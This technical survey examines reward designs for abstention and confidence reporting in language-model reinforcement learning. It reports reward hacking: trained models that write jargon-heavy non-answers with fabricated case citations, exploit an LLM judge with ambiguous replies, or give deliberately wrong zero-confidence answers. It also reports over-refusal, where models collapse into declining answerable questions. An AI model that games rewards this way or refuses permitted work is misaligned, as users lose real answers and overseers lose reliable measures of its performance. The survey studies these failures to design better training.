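"I don't know" earns a reward of 1 because it makes no claim that a web page could contradict. Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with this reward and tested it on PopQA, a set of short factual questions, and GPQA, the graduate-level science questions. In both tests they told the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain. Some figures below are calculated from the published error rates and accuracies.

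| Test | | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Attempted pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA | Before | 20% | 71.2% | 8% | 22.3% |
| PopQA | After | 18% | 26.8% | 55.2% | 40.2% |
| GPQA | Before | 49% | 50.0% | 1% | 49.4% |
| GPQA | After | 44% | 28.3% | 27.5% | 60.9% |

The model lost few correct answers, and most of its new abstentions replaced wrong ones. Training hadn't made it forget anything. When told to make its best guess, it got 20.6% right on PopQA and 48.8% on GPQA, slightly more than before training.

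Chen and colleagues explain this with the KL penalty. A correct answer already earns the full reward, so replacing it with an abstention increases the penalty without increasing the reward. Replacing a wrong answer with an abstention raises the reward from 0 to 1, which outweighs the penalty. The model can therefore get a high reward with the smallest penalty by keeping its correct answers and replacing the wrong ones with abstentions.

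The mathematics supports this, at least for an ideal learner. If training maximizes the average reward minus β times the KL divergence from the original model, the best possible policy has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here π_ref(y | x) is the probability that the original model gives response y to prompt x, and r(x, y) is the reward. The probabilities of two responses with the same reward are multiplied by the same factor, so their ratio doesn't change. When β is small, wrong answers almost vanish, and correct answers and abstentions keep their original ratio.

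Suppose the original model answers one question correctly 90% of the time and abstains 1% of the time. After training removes the wrong answers, it is correct 99% of the time. On a second question, the original model is correct 2% of the time and abstains 10% of the time, so after training it abstains 83% of the time. The rewards are the same for both questions, but the KL penalty preserves the original model's ratio of correct answers to abstentions. Without that penalty, always abstaining and always answering correctly would be equally good under the objective.

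The trained model didn't fully behave like this ideal learner. It still gave many wrong answers, and its correct answers fell slightly, although the formula implies they should rise. The penalty was also weak, with a coefficient of 0.001 for Qwen3-8B, the same as in TruthRL, and 0.003 for the smaller Qwen3-4B.

Chen and colleagues tested different penalty coefficients. At 0.001, the model learned to give very short, uninformative responses, which reduced errors but lowered its score on AlpacaEval, a test of response quality in open-ended chat. At 0.003, it stayed informative. This supports the claim that the penalty keeps the model from collapsing into useless responses, but the experiment measured the quality of long responses, not abstention on short questions. The result also seems inconsistent with the main 8B model, which they trained at 0.001 and which kept nearly all of its AlpacaEval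 score.

A second safeguard may have mattered as much. The researchers stopped training whenever a version of the model lost more than 10% on any of ten tests of general ability, including AlpacaEval. A model moving towards universal refusal would probably have failed one of these tests, so the rule could have ended training before the model got far. The researchers don't report what happens without this rule.

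The training task was different too. Agarwal et al. and Jha et al. trained on problems with one right answer, where the only way to avoid a possible error is to abstain. Chen et al. trained on users' requests to OpenAI's models, chosen because the responses contained facts that could be checked. In a long response, the model can leave out the doubtful claims and keep the rest. Training reduced the average number of claims in a biography from 30.0 to 13.6, but the number of correct claims only fell from 8.8 to 8.6.

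All three explanations may be partly right, and the experiments don't separate them. A run with the same reward on short questions, without a KL penalty or early stopping, would show how much the reward itself contributes.

### Non-answers that nobody meant to reward

A reward can also favour non-answers even if it has no entry for abstention. In *Better Call Reward* (presented at ICML 2026), Sahoo and Shenk trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on legal questions. Their reward measured only how much a response looked like legal writing, based on its number of citations, density of legal jargon and length. They built it to study reward hacking, in which a model raises its reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage.

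Before training, the model gave a usable yes or no to 90% of 320 yes/no questions from 16 tasks in LegalBench, a legal-reasoning benchmark. After training, it did so for only 10.9% and otherwise produced long, citation-heavy text that never reached an answer. Accuracy over all the questions fell from 50% to 7.2%. In the trained model's responses, 89.3% of the citations were structurally implausible, and many were slightly altered names of real landmark cases.

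The break-even formula doesn't apply here because it requires a correct answer to earn more than a wrong one. This reward ignored the answer, so a response earned nothing extra for saying "yes" or "no". Sahoo and Shenk prove that abstaining is the best response to any reward of this kind that doesn't penalize abstention. Adding only that penalty would be a poor fix, because the model would have a reason to answer but still no reason to answer correctly.

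They describe the collapse as strategic rather than a loss of ability, because accuracy on the questions the model answered rose from 55.6% to 65.7%. The 65.7% comes from only 35 answers, 23 of them correct, so the rise could easily be chance. The questions it still answered may also have been easier. The result shows that the model could still answer some questions, but it is weak evidence that its legal reasoning remained intact.

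These responses are not abstentions in the usual sense either, because the model never expressed uncertainty, so they are harder to notice than "I don't know". Wrong yes/no answers fell from 40% of questions to under 4%. A test that counted only those would have shown a large improvement, even though the model had stopped answering and was inventing its citations.

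## Reward rules that keep a model answering

A fixed reward table gives a model the same reward for abstaining whether or not it could have answered the question. The solver–auditor experiments rotated between reward profiles, but every question in a round still shared one profile. Other researchers have made the abstention reward depend on the question, changed how training weighs rare successes, or left training unchanged and used the abstention reward only to decide when a trained model should stop.

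### Rewarding abstention only when there is no answer

If the developer already knows which questions have answers, the reward can depend on that label. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026), in *Abstain-R1*, trained a model with 3 billion parameters on a mix of about 70% answerable and 30% unanswerable questions. One of their unanswerable examples asks for the value of x² + y but never defines y. The rewards are:

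| Response | Answerable question | Unanswerable question |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 1 | – |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 |
| "I don't know", and names what is missing | −1 | 1 |
| "I don't know", without naming it | −1 | 0.3 |

A model that abstains on the example and points out that y is undefined earns 1. It earns 0.3 if it abstains but asks for some other detail, and 0 if it gives a number. A second language model compares the explanation with a reference. Correctly formatted responses earn an extra 1, whether they answer or abstain.

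Liang and colleagues first taught the model the format with 4,600 example responses, then trained it with GRPO. They varied the penalty for abstaining on answerable questions. The table shows the results on their own test of about 2,900 questions and includes a version trained without any unanswerable questions.

| Version | Answerable: correct | Answerable: abstained | Unanswerable: abstained | Unanswerable: named what was missing |
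|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 48.8% | 18.8% | 9.4% | 0.6% |
| Penalty of 0 | 46.1% | 36.2% | 82.4% | 63.8% |
| Penalty of 0.5 | 57.1% | 22.8% | 63.9% | 50.4% |
| Penalty of 1 | 57.2% | 20.4% | 68.1% | 55.1% |
| No unanswerable questions | 67.5% | 0.5% | 4.4% | 3.1% |

Without the penalty, the model abstained on more than a third of the questions that had answers. A penalty of 0.5 raised the share of these questions it answered correctly by 11 percentage points, but increasing the penalty to 1 made little further difference. As Liang and colleagues say, their model preserved its performance on answerable questions compared with the model before training. But the last row shows that a version trained without unanswerable questions got 10 percentage points more of the answerable ones right.

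The model can also earn the 0.3 reward by abstaining without saying what information is missing. A model trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the example responses, abstained on 65.1% of unanswerable questions but named the missing information on only 8.5%.

A bigger problem arises when a question has an answer the model doesn't know. A wrong answer then earns 0 and an abstention −1, so guessing is always better. The model therefore learns to spot faulty questions rather than recognize the limits of its own knowledge. Suppose it can name what an unanswerable question is missing 80% of the time, so that abstaining on one earns 0.86 on average. Even if it were certain to get every answerable question wrong, it would score higher by guessing whenever a question was more than 46% likely to be answerable.

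### Using the success rate of sampled attempts

Most training questions have an answer, and what the developer lacks is a label for whether this particular model can find it. GRPO offers a substitute because it already samples several responses to each question. In TIAR, Pan and colleagues count the correct and wrong answers in the group, ignore the abstentions, and call the share of attempts that succeeded p̂. With rewards of 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, they derive this abstention reward:

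$$r_a = (1-\hat{p}) - \hat{p} = 1 - 2\hat{p}$$

The first term is the expected loss that abstaining avoids, and the second is the expected gain it gives up. Abstaining earns 1 if every attempt fails, 0 if half succeed and −1 if all succeed.

This rule keeps the 50% threshold of the (1, 0, −1) table, although Pan and colleagues offer it as an improvement on that fixed threshold. Answering earns 2p − 1 on average and abstaining earns 1 − 2p, so the two are equal when p is 0.5. The new rule doubles the difference between the two average rewards. If the model succeeds 25% of the time, abstaining beats answering by 0.5 under the fixed table and by 1 under the new rule.

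Using this reward directly has a side effect in GRPO. On a hard question, a higher abstention reward raises the group's average, which reduces the advantage of the few correct answers. Pan and colleagues therefore calculate the advantages with the fixed table first, then add 1 − 2p̂ to the advantage of each abstention. For a group with one correct answer, three wrong ones and four abstentions, p̂ is 0.25 and the advantages are:

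| Method | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed abstention reward of 0 | +1.89 | +0.38 | −1.13 |
| Abstention reward of 0.5, used directly | +1.26 | +0.63 | −1.26 |
| TIAR | +1.89 | +0.88 | −1.13 |

Both versions were tested on AbstentionBench, whose datasets mix questions a model should answer with ones it should not. Using the reward directly lowered average accuracy from 67.07% to 66.31% and barely changed the abstention F1 score, which combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declines with the share of its abstentions that are warranted.

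The benefit of TIAR is small. After training on 656 factual questions, Llama-3.1-8B had a higher abstention F1 with TIAR than with the fixed table on 17 of 31 datasets, and its average accuracy was almost the same (72.6% against 72.7%). Each result comes from a single run. When the researchers added 0.3 times the adjustment, accuracy on one dataset, FreshQA, fell to 37%, compared with 54% for no adjustment and 55% for the full one. It is hard to see why a weak adjustment would give lower accuracy than both, so the variation between runs may be larger than the gain from TIAR.

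The fixed table did not cause universal refusal in this experiment, so the experiment doesn't show whether TIAR would prevent it. TIAR might make universal refusal more likely, because it can increase the advantage of abstaining. In a group with four wrong answers and four abstentions, each abstention has an advantage of +1 under the fixed table and +2 under TIAR.

### Groups with no correct answer

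In *KARL*, Gao, Huang and colleagues (2026) sampled eight responses per question from Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on two sets of factual questions. They looked only at groups that mixed abstentions with other responses, since only those could teach the model something about abstaining. Groups with only wrong answers and abstentions were the most common. In these groups, rewarding abstention even slightly more than a wrong answer makes the model more likely to abstain.

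They then trained Llama-3.1-8B with the (1, 0, −1) table on Natural Questions, a set of questions people had typed into a search engine. Accuracy dropped early in training at every batch size they tried. With 64 questions per update, the model soon abstained on every question, which left it no signal to learn from. TruthRL had kept the same model answering with the same rewards, so a table that works in one training run can fail in another.

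KARL, their alternative, checks whether any response in the group is correct:

| Group of eight responses | Correct | Abstention | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one correct | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| None correct | – | 1 | −1 |

Suppose a group has one correct answer, one abstention and six wrong answers. Under the fixed table, the abstention's advantage is +0.90, because it scores higher than the six wrong answers. Under KARL, its advantage is −0.38, the same as a wrong answer's.

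However, this reward changes nothing in the groups that caused the trouble. When no response is correct, GRPO's normalization gives the same advantages for rewards of 1 and −1 as for 0 and −1. The remedy for those groups is a separate first stage of training, in which half of the questions use the binary reward of 1 or 0. Wrong answers and abstentions then earn the same, so a group containing only those two has no effect. In the second stage, every question uses the KARL reward. Results for Llama on Natural Questions fit this explanation:

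| Training | Correct | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% |
| Fixed table (1, 0, −1) | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% |
| KARL reward only, no binary questions | 36.0% | 14.0% | 50.0% |
| First stage only | 50.6% | 31.4% | 18.0% |
| Both stages | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% |
| Both stages, first stage all binary | 55.5% | 44.5% | 0.0% |

The KARL reward on its own did little better than the fixed table. Adding the mixed first stage gave 7 more correct answers per 100 questions, but also about 3 more wrong ones. In the last row, the model stopped abstaining during the first stage, so the second stage had no abstentions to reinforce, as happened with Granite on MATH.

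Whether KARL is better than the fixed table depends on how the principal values errors. With Qwen2.5-7B on the same questions, the fixed table gave 11.9% correct and 5.1% wrong answers, while KARL gave 26.3% correct and 24.2% wrong. If each error cancels a correct answer, the fixed table scores 6.8 points and KARL scores 2.1. Gao and colleagues use a reliability score that gives more weight to coverage, and KARL scores 51.3 on it, compared with 26.0 for the fixed table.

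The researchers also found that when a language model judged responses as correct, wrong or abstained, the model being trained learned to exploit this judge by writing ambiguous responses. The judge could count such a response as correct if it contained the right answer and as an abstention if it did not. The researchers now search for phrases such as "I don't know" first and send only the remaining responses to the judge.

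### How much eight attempts reveal

A group's success rate is a noisy estimate of the model's knowledge. If the model answers a question correctly 10% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail 43% of the time. KARL would reward abstaining in those groups and penalize it in the rest, although the model's knowledge hasn't changed.

The group size also sets a hidden threshold. Suppose the other n responses in the group are all attempts, each with a chance p of being correct. An abstention earns 1 if they all fail, which has probability (1 − p)ⁿ, and −1 otherwise. An attempt earns 1 with probability p and −1 otherwise, so the two options are equal when

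$$(1-p)^n = p$$

This threshold is about 20% for a group of eight, 32% for a group of four and 13% for a group of sixteen, though the paper does not calculate it. In the experiment, the model abstained more often with four responses per question than with eight (56.8% against 40.6%) and answered fewer questions correctly (32.2% against 42.7%). Sixteen responses gave almost the same results as eight.

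The accuracy needed to make answering worthwhile also rises as the model abstains more. If only three of the other seven responses are attempts, the threshold is again 32%, and if none are, abstaining always earns 1. The rising threshold could speed up a collapse that has already begun.

Lucky guesses cause the opposite error. On a multiple-choice question with four options, eight random guesses include at least one correct answer 90% of the time. KARL would then treat the question as one the model can answer and penalize abstaining. Easy training questions also discourage abstention. When Gao and colleagues trained on questions that the original model got right about 90% of the time, the final model abstained on only 0.5% of test questions and got 51.0% wrong. Training on questions that the original model got right about 10% of the time worked nearly as well as training on the standard set.

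TIAR uses the observed success rate, p̂, itself, so one lucky answer matters less when there are many attempts. But if the true success rate is 40%, there is still a 17% chance that more than half of eight attempts succeed, and TIAR will then discourage abstention when it should encourage it. If seven responses abstain and one attempts an answer, p̂ can only be 0 or 1, so that attempt moves the advantage of all seven abstentions up or down by the maximum amount.

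A cap on abstention requires no estimate for each question. SYLVA, a training method with such a cap, sets it at 40% of responses, above which abstaining earns nothing. The other rewards determine how strongly this discourages further abstention. Above the cap, the break-even accuracy is zero if a wrong answer also earns 0, but it is still 50% if a wrong answer earns −1.

No single cap suits every set of tasks. The untrained Llama model answered 38.7% of Natural Questions correctly. If it could solve no more than that and abstained on exactly 40%, it would still get at least 21% wrong. The untrained coding solver got about 85% of LiveCodeBench tasks wrong, so under the same assumptions it would still get at least 45% wrong.

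### Giving rare successes more weight

When a model refuses almost every question, correct answers become so rare that ordinary training can hardly reinforce them. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by changing what training maximizes. Its method, GracefulRL, sorts responses into successes, fallbacks and errors. A fallback can be abstaining, undoing changes to a database, or handing the task to another model.

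A success is worth 1, a fallback c and an error 0, with c between 0 and 1. By the break-even formula, c is also the accuracy above which an attempt is worth more than a fallback. If p_S, p_F and p_E are the probabilities of the three outcomes, ordinary training maximizes the average reward, p_S + c·p_F. GracefulRL instead maximizes

$$(1-c)\log p_S + c\log(1-p_E)$$

The first term rewards success, and the second rewards avoiding errors, whether by succeeding or falling back. Because of the logarithm, doubling the success rate from 1% to 2% adds as much to the first term as doubling it from 40% to 80%.

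For each question, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sample N responses and count the successes (N_S) and fallbacks (N_F).
2. Give each success a weight of (1 − c)/(N_S + ε) + c/(N_S + N_F + ε). Give each fallback only the second of those terms, and each error 0.
3. Subtract the group's average weight, then reinforce responses that are above zero and discourage those below it.

The constant ε keeps the weights from becoming too large when successes are rare. Suppose c is 0.4, ε is 1, and a group has one success, four fallbacks and three errors. The success gets a weight of 0.37 and each fallback 0.07. The average is 0.08, so training strongly reinforces the success and slightly discourages the fallbacks. With the ordinary rewards of 1, 0.4 and 0, the average would be 0.325, and training would reinforce the fallbacks too.

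Arora and colleagues compared GracefulRL with RLOO, a method similar to GRPO that measures each response's reward against the average reward of the others in its group. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on maths problems with c at 0.4. The RLOO model ended up abstaining on every training problem. The GracefulRL model was correct 21% of the time and abstained 58% of the time, which leaves 21% wrong.

Under the original rewards, though, the gain is small. GracefulRL's result earns an average of 0.21 + 0.4 × 0.58 = 0.442 per problem, while abstaining on every problem earns 0.4. Half of the model's attempts succeeded, only slightly above the 40% at which attempting and abstaining earn the same average reward. A user who wants problems solved would still much prefer this model to one that never answers.

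A larger model, Qwen3-4B-Base, did better. The researchers trained it at five values of c at once and added a matching instruction to each prompt, from always attempting an answer (c = 0) to being careful and avoiding guesses (c = 0.8). On AIME, a difficult maths competition, the error rate was 79.1% with the least cautious instruction and 8.9% with the most cautious, while the success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower with the most cautious. Instructions can therefore make the same model much more or less cautious. When Mohamadi and colleagues trained a model on stated penalties, its abstention rate changed by only 8 points, although they used a different model and easier problems.

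The researchers also used a small maze task to test how sensitive ordinary training is to c, the fallback reward. In the maze, a network can either try to reach a goal within 50 steps or walk to a safe square nearby. Under RLOO, a fallback reward of 0.1 made it stop using the safe square, while every value they tried from 0.3 upwards made it give up on the goal. Only 0.2, close to its initial success rate, kept both behaviours. With the same rewards of 1, 0.1 and 0, the coding solver instead collapsed into refusal, so the useful range varies between tasks. Adding a bonus for varied behaviour, a common remedy for models that settle on one action too early, did not prevent the collapse in the maze.

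Caution can even raise the success rate. In Minesweeper, a player who uncovers a mine loses. Arora and colleagues counted a game that ended safely but unfinished as a fallback. With no reward for fallbacks, a trained model won 67.4% of games and hit a mine in 17.0%. With c at 0.5, GracefulRL won 77.4% and hit a mine in 6.0%. The researchers suggest that learning to play safely leads the model to positions that are easier to win from. RLOO with the same c did not win or lose any games.

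### The cost of continuing to try

GracefulRL keeps a model answering partly by making it attempt tasks on which it will probably fail. If the model succeeds with probability p whenever it tries, and p is below c, the objective is highest when it attempts the task this share of the time:

$$\frac{1-c}{1-p}$$

At c = 0.4 and p = 0.1, the model tries two-thirds of the time, whereas a model that maximized the average reward would never try. The formula assumes unlimited samples. In practice, some groups of samples contain no successes and push the model only towards falling back, so a trained model can try less often than the formula implies.

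GracefulRL can still collapse because of the same limitation. Arora and colleagues prove that their objective keeps a usable training signal near universal refusal, but the proof applies to exact averages over all possible responses, not to finite samples. In the maze with c at 0.8, runs with 16 and 32 attempts per update collapsed into always falling back, and only the run with 64 still had some successes. The language-model experiments used 32 responses per question, four times as many as KARL or TIAR.

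The researchers also kept ordinary training but set the fallback reward to a fraction of the model's recent success rate, so that attempting an answer would still earn more reward on average. This led to too little abstention rather than too much. The smaller maths model had almost stopped abstaining by step 260 of 1,500. The larger one abstained up to about 30% of the time, then abruptly stopped around step 850 and finished with about 57% of its responses wrong. TIAR calculates a success rate for each question, but this method used one average for all questions at a given level of caution. Its fallback reward was therefore the same for easy and hard problems, and always below the average success rate.

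### Stopping partway through an answer

These training rules apply to finished responses, but signs that a response will fail often appear well before its end. In *Knowing When to Quit*, Davidov, Cohen and colleagues (2026) estimate after each token the chance that the final answer will be correct. When a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, this chance is also the expected reward from continuing. If it falls below the abstention reward, the system stops and abstains.

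For example, if abstaining earns a reward of 0.4, a model with a 55% chance of solving a problem continues. If a mistake in the algebra then lowers its chance to 25%, continuing has an expected reward of 0.25, so the model stops and saves the remaining computation.

Davidov and colleagues trained a small network to make this estimate from the language model's internal activations, using partial responses labelled by whether the final answer was correct. The language model's weights don't change, so a badly chosen abstention reward can't train it into universal refusal. A reward above every estimate would still make the system abstain every time, but the developer could fix this just by lowering the reward.

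On OlympiadBench, a set of hard maths problems, the small model Phi-3 gets 16% right without abstaining. When the system abstained on 90% of the problems, 64% of the remaining answers were correct, compared with 34% for the baseline methods. For Qwen2.5, abstention raised this share from 43% to 91%, compared with 75% for the best baseline. These are extreme settings. Out of 100 problems, Phi-3's correct answers would fall from 16 to about 6 and its wrong answers from 84 to about 4.

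Davidov and colleagues prove that, with perfect estimates, this rule never has a lower expected reward than letting the model finish every answer, but it can do worse than waiting one more step before deciding. Suppose the chance of success is 35% and the abstention reward is 0.4, so the rule stops. If the next step would reveal either a 70% chance or no chance at all, with equal probability, taking that step before deciding would be better. The model would continue half the time, for an expected reward of 0.7, and stop the other half, for a reward of 0.4, which averages 0.55.

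Real estimates also contain errors, so the rule will stop some good answers and let some bad ones through. Because it checks after every token, a single estimate that is too low is enough to end a response that would have been correct.

### What each rule needs

| Rule | Information it needs | A situation in which it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-R1 | Labels for which questions have answers, and what is missing from the rest | The question has an answer that the model doesn't know |
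| TIAR | Several attempts at each question | Most responses abstain, so few attempts remain |
| KARL | Several attempts, and training questions that are not too easy | Lucky guesses make the model look knowledgeable |
| SYLVA | The overall abstention rate | More tasks than the cap allows are beyond the model |
| GracefulRL | Many attempts at each question | Successes are too rare to appear in the sample |
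| Knowing When to Quit | A reliable estimate of success during the response | A response looks bad but would have recovered |

Unanswerable questions are easy to label when the developer creates them, for example by deleting a necessary fact from a maths problem. Labelling questions collected from users takes more work, because someone has to establish that no answer exists. The labels stay the same as the model improves, which suits questions with missing information but not questions that are only too hard for the current model.

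Sampling adapts to the model as it learns, but it takes more compute as responses get longer. Natural Questions can be answered with a short phrase, and Gao and colleagues limited responses to 64 tokens. A coding agent may work for hours on one task, so 32 attempts at every task could take too much compute to be practical. Arora and colleagues did not test coding agents or other long tasks because they lacked the computing power. An estimate made during the response could reduce compute the most on such tasks, since failing attempts can be stopped early, but training the estimator first requires running enough attempts to completion.

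Apart from the abstention count in SYLVA, all of this information depends on a reliable checker. If the checker misses a bug in a median function, p̂ rises, KARL treats the task as solvable, GracefulRL reinforces the faulty code, and the estimator learns that similar code leads to success. A checker that rejects correct functions has the opposite effect, as in TruthRL. Adjusting the abstention reward to the model's measured success therefore doesn't solve the problem of silent failures, because the measurement counts them as successes.

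## Stating confidence instead of refusing

Another way to prevent universal refusal is to remove abstention from training. The model answers every question and reports a confidence between 0 and 1. At deployment, software shows the answer only if the confidence reaches a threshold, and otherwise shows "I don't know". If a model writes a median function and reports a confidence of 0.6, a user with a threshold of 0.5 sees the function and a user with a threshold of 0.75 doesn't.

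The model can't learn to refuse, because refusing isn't an option during training. But it could learn to report confidence that is too high or too low, so the reward has to favour honest reports.

### How the Brier score rewards honesty

A scoring rule takes the reported confidence and whether the answer was right, and returns a score. The rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true chance of being right, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. A standard example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for judging forecasts:

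$$(q - c)^2$$

Here q is the reported confidence, and c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The score is a penalty, so lower is better. Suppose a model is right 30% of the time on some type of question:

| Reported confidence | Penalty when right | Penalty when wrong | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.57 |

Claiming 0.9 helps slightly when the model is right, but costs much more in the 70% of cases where it is wrong. For a model whose true chance of being right is p, the average penalty is

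$$(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The first term is zero only when q equals p, so honest reporting always gives the lowest average penalty. Some sensible-looking rules lack this property. If the penalty were the absolute difference between q and c, the same model would lose 0.42 on average by reporting 0.3 and only 0.30 by reporting 0.

Damani and colleagues combine the Brier score with the usual point for a correct answer. They call the method reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), and its reward is

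$$c - (q-c)^2$$

| Reported confidence | Reward when right | Reward when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.51 | −0.09 |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | −0.81 |
| 1 | 1 | −1 |

The worst outcome is a wrong answer given with full confidence, although the reward has no separate entry for it. Agarwal and colleagues needed an auditor to separate silent failures from caught ones, whereas here the model's own stated confidence determines the penalty for an error. A confident error is the kind most likely to pass the deployment threshold and reach a user without a warning, though it isn't quite the same as a silent failure.

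If a model is right half the time but the checker used in training also accepts 20% of its wrong answers, the model earns the most reward by stating a confidence of 0.6, not 0.5.

The RLCR reward is closely related to the tables that pay for abstaining. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, a wrong one 0 and an abstention t, so the break-even accuracy is t. The model reports q, and the software abstains whenever q is below t. If every t from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the average reward is

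$$cq + \frac{1-q^2}{2} = \frac{1 + c - (q-c)^2}{2}$$

This is the RLCR reward on a different scale. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses this kind of averaging to avoid the instability of training on one sampled threshold at a time. The model is trained for every threshold at once, so the developer doesn't have to pick one beforehand.

### RLCR against the binary reward

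Damani and colleagues presented RLCR at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on two sets of tasks:

- **HotpotQA** has factual questions that require combining information from two paragraphs. The researchers removed one or both of those paragraphs from two-thirds of the 20,000 training questions, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.
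- **Big-Math** is a large collection of maths problems, from which they took 15,000 with numerical answers.

The model reasons, answers, analyzes what could be wrong, and then states its confidence as a number. The comparison model was trained on the same tasks with a reward of 1 or 0, and stated its confidence only during testing.

The table uses two measures of confidence. Calibration error groups answers by reported confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, so 0 is perfect. A model could score well on this by reporting its average accuracy every time, which would be useless for choosing which answers to show. The table therefore also reports AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

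| Training | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC | Accuracy on other tasks | Calibration error on other tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, binary | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| HotpotQA, RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |
| Maths, binary | 72.9% | 0.26 | 0.47 | 52.5% | 0.49 |
| Maths, RLCR | 72.7% | 0.10 | 0.67 | 50.9% | 0.25 |

RLCR made confidence much more accurate while producing almost as many correct answers. The model trained with a binary reward reported confidence above 0.9 for nearly everything, so no threshold could have separated its correct answers from its wrong ones. RLCR's confidence scores are useful for ranking answers but far from reliable, since a random wrong answer still scores higher than a random correct one about 30% of the time. Its calibration is also much worse on tasks unlike those in training.

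Most of the improvement comes from the reward rather than from asking the model to analyze its doubts. On HotpotQA, adding the analysis step to the binary model lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. Removing the step from the RLCR model raised its error from 0.03 to 0.09 but cut the average response from 249 tokens to 113, close to the binary model's 92.

The size of the gain depends on the model. With OLMo-2-7B, RLCR cut the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09, but with Qwen3-8B it fell only from 0.36 to 0.23.

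A strong alternative is to train a second 7B model as a classifier that predicts whether the binary model's answers are right. On maths, this classifier matched RLCR's calibration error and was better at ranking right answers above wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.78. It did worse than RLCR on unfamiliar tasks, and it requires running two large models.

### Why the Brier score needs a reward for being right

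A model trained on the Brier score alone can improve its score by giving worse answers. When its stated confidence matches its probability p of being right, its average penalty is p(1 − p), which is largest when the model is right half the time. A model that is right 30% of the time has an average penalty of 0.21. If it instead gives an answer that is certainly wrong and states 0% confidence, the penalty is zero.

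Damani and colleagues saw this happen when they took a model already trained for accuracy and continued training it with only the Brier score as the reward. It learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to 0%. Its calibration was perfect, but it was as useless as a model that refuses everything. When they applied the Brier reward to the analysis and confidence but not the answer, accuracy stayed at 62.0%, but the AUROC was only 0.53.

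The other remedy is to pay for correct answers too. With a weight of α on correctness, an honest model's expected reward is

$$\alpha p - p(1-p)$$

| True accuracy | Brier score only (α = 0) | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | −0.09 | 0.01 | 0.11 |
| 30% | −0.21 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| 50% | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 90% | −0.09 | 0.81 | 1.71 |

RLCR gives correctness a weight of 1, and Damani and colleagues prove that this is enough to keep the expected reward from falling as accuracy rises. Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, argue for a weight above 1. At exactly 1, a model that reports 0 confidence gets a reward of 0 whether it is right or wrong, so finding a better answer doesn't immediately raise its reward. Even if its reported confidence rises to match its accuracy, going from 0% to 10% accuracy adds only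 0.01 to the expected reward, compared with 0.11 at a weight of 2.

The two results are compatible because one concerns which policy is best and the other concerns whether the reward pushes the model towards that policy during training. RLCR's accuracy shows that a weight of 1 can work in practice. A higher weight matters most when many training questions are nearly impossible for the model.

The choice of scoring rule also matters. The logarithmic score is also proper, but its penalty for a confident error has no upper limit. With a weight of 1 on correctness, a model whose chance of being right is below about 65% scores better under this rule by giving a deliberately wrong answer with confidence 0. Damani and colleagues tested this on a toy task in which the model had to guess the next draw from five options after seeing at most five draws. Under the logarithmic score, it gave an invalid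 answer with confidence 0 almost every time. Under the Brier version, it kept guessing and was right 34.4% of the time. The logarithmic version did not collapse in this way on HotpotQA, where it reached 59.5% accuracy, so the risk depends on how uncertain the model is about the questions.

### Results from training without refusals

Che and colleagues found that a model trained with error penalties learned to refuse questions it could still answer. They propose having the model answer every question and state its confidence instead. Unlike a model that always refuses, this model keeps getting a reward that depends on whether it was right, so if its confidence is too low, correct answers raise it.

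This protection requires more than a proper scoring rule. In a simulation, Che and colleagues made the Brier reward constant for all reports below the threshold of 0.75. The rule was still weakly proper, since honest reports did at least as well as any other. But once a report fell below the threshold, the reward gave no incentive to correct it, and the model's confidence settled at 0.7499.

They then trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on short factual questions, with a weight of 2 on correctness. On 80% of the questions, the original model was right 15–35% of the time, and on the other 20% it was right at least 90% of the time. The deployment threshold was 0.818, the break-even accuracy for an error penalty of 4.5.

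| Model | Coverage before | Coverage after | Final accuracy | Final Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, three runs | 0.47 | 0.78–0.81 | 0.69 | 0.22 |
| 7B, one run | 0.42 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.05 |

The 1.5B model's accuracy started at 0.43 and its Brier score at 0.27, so coverage, accuracy and calibration all improved together.

The coverage figures are for questions the model usually gets right, so the ideal is close to 1. Even after training, the 1.5B system would withhold about a fifth of the answers that were worth showing. An accuracy of 0.43 is far below 0.9, so the accuracy figures must include harder questions. The two columns therefore can't be combined to find how many displayed answers were right.

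It is also unclear how much the confidence report contributed to the higher accuracy. Each correct answer received a reward of 2, and a binary reward might have raised accuracy just as much. Che and colleagues compared their fix with training that allowed refusals, not with a binary reward.

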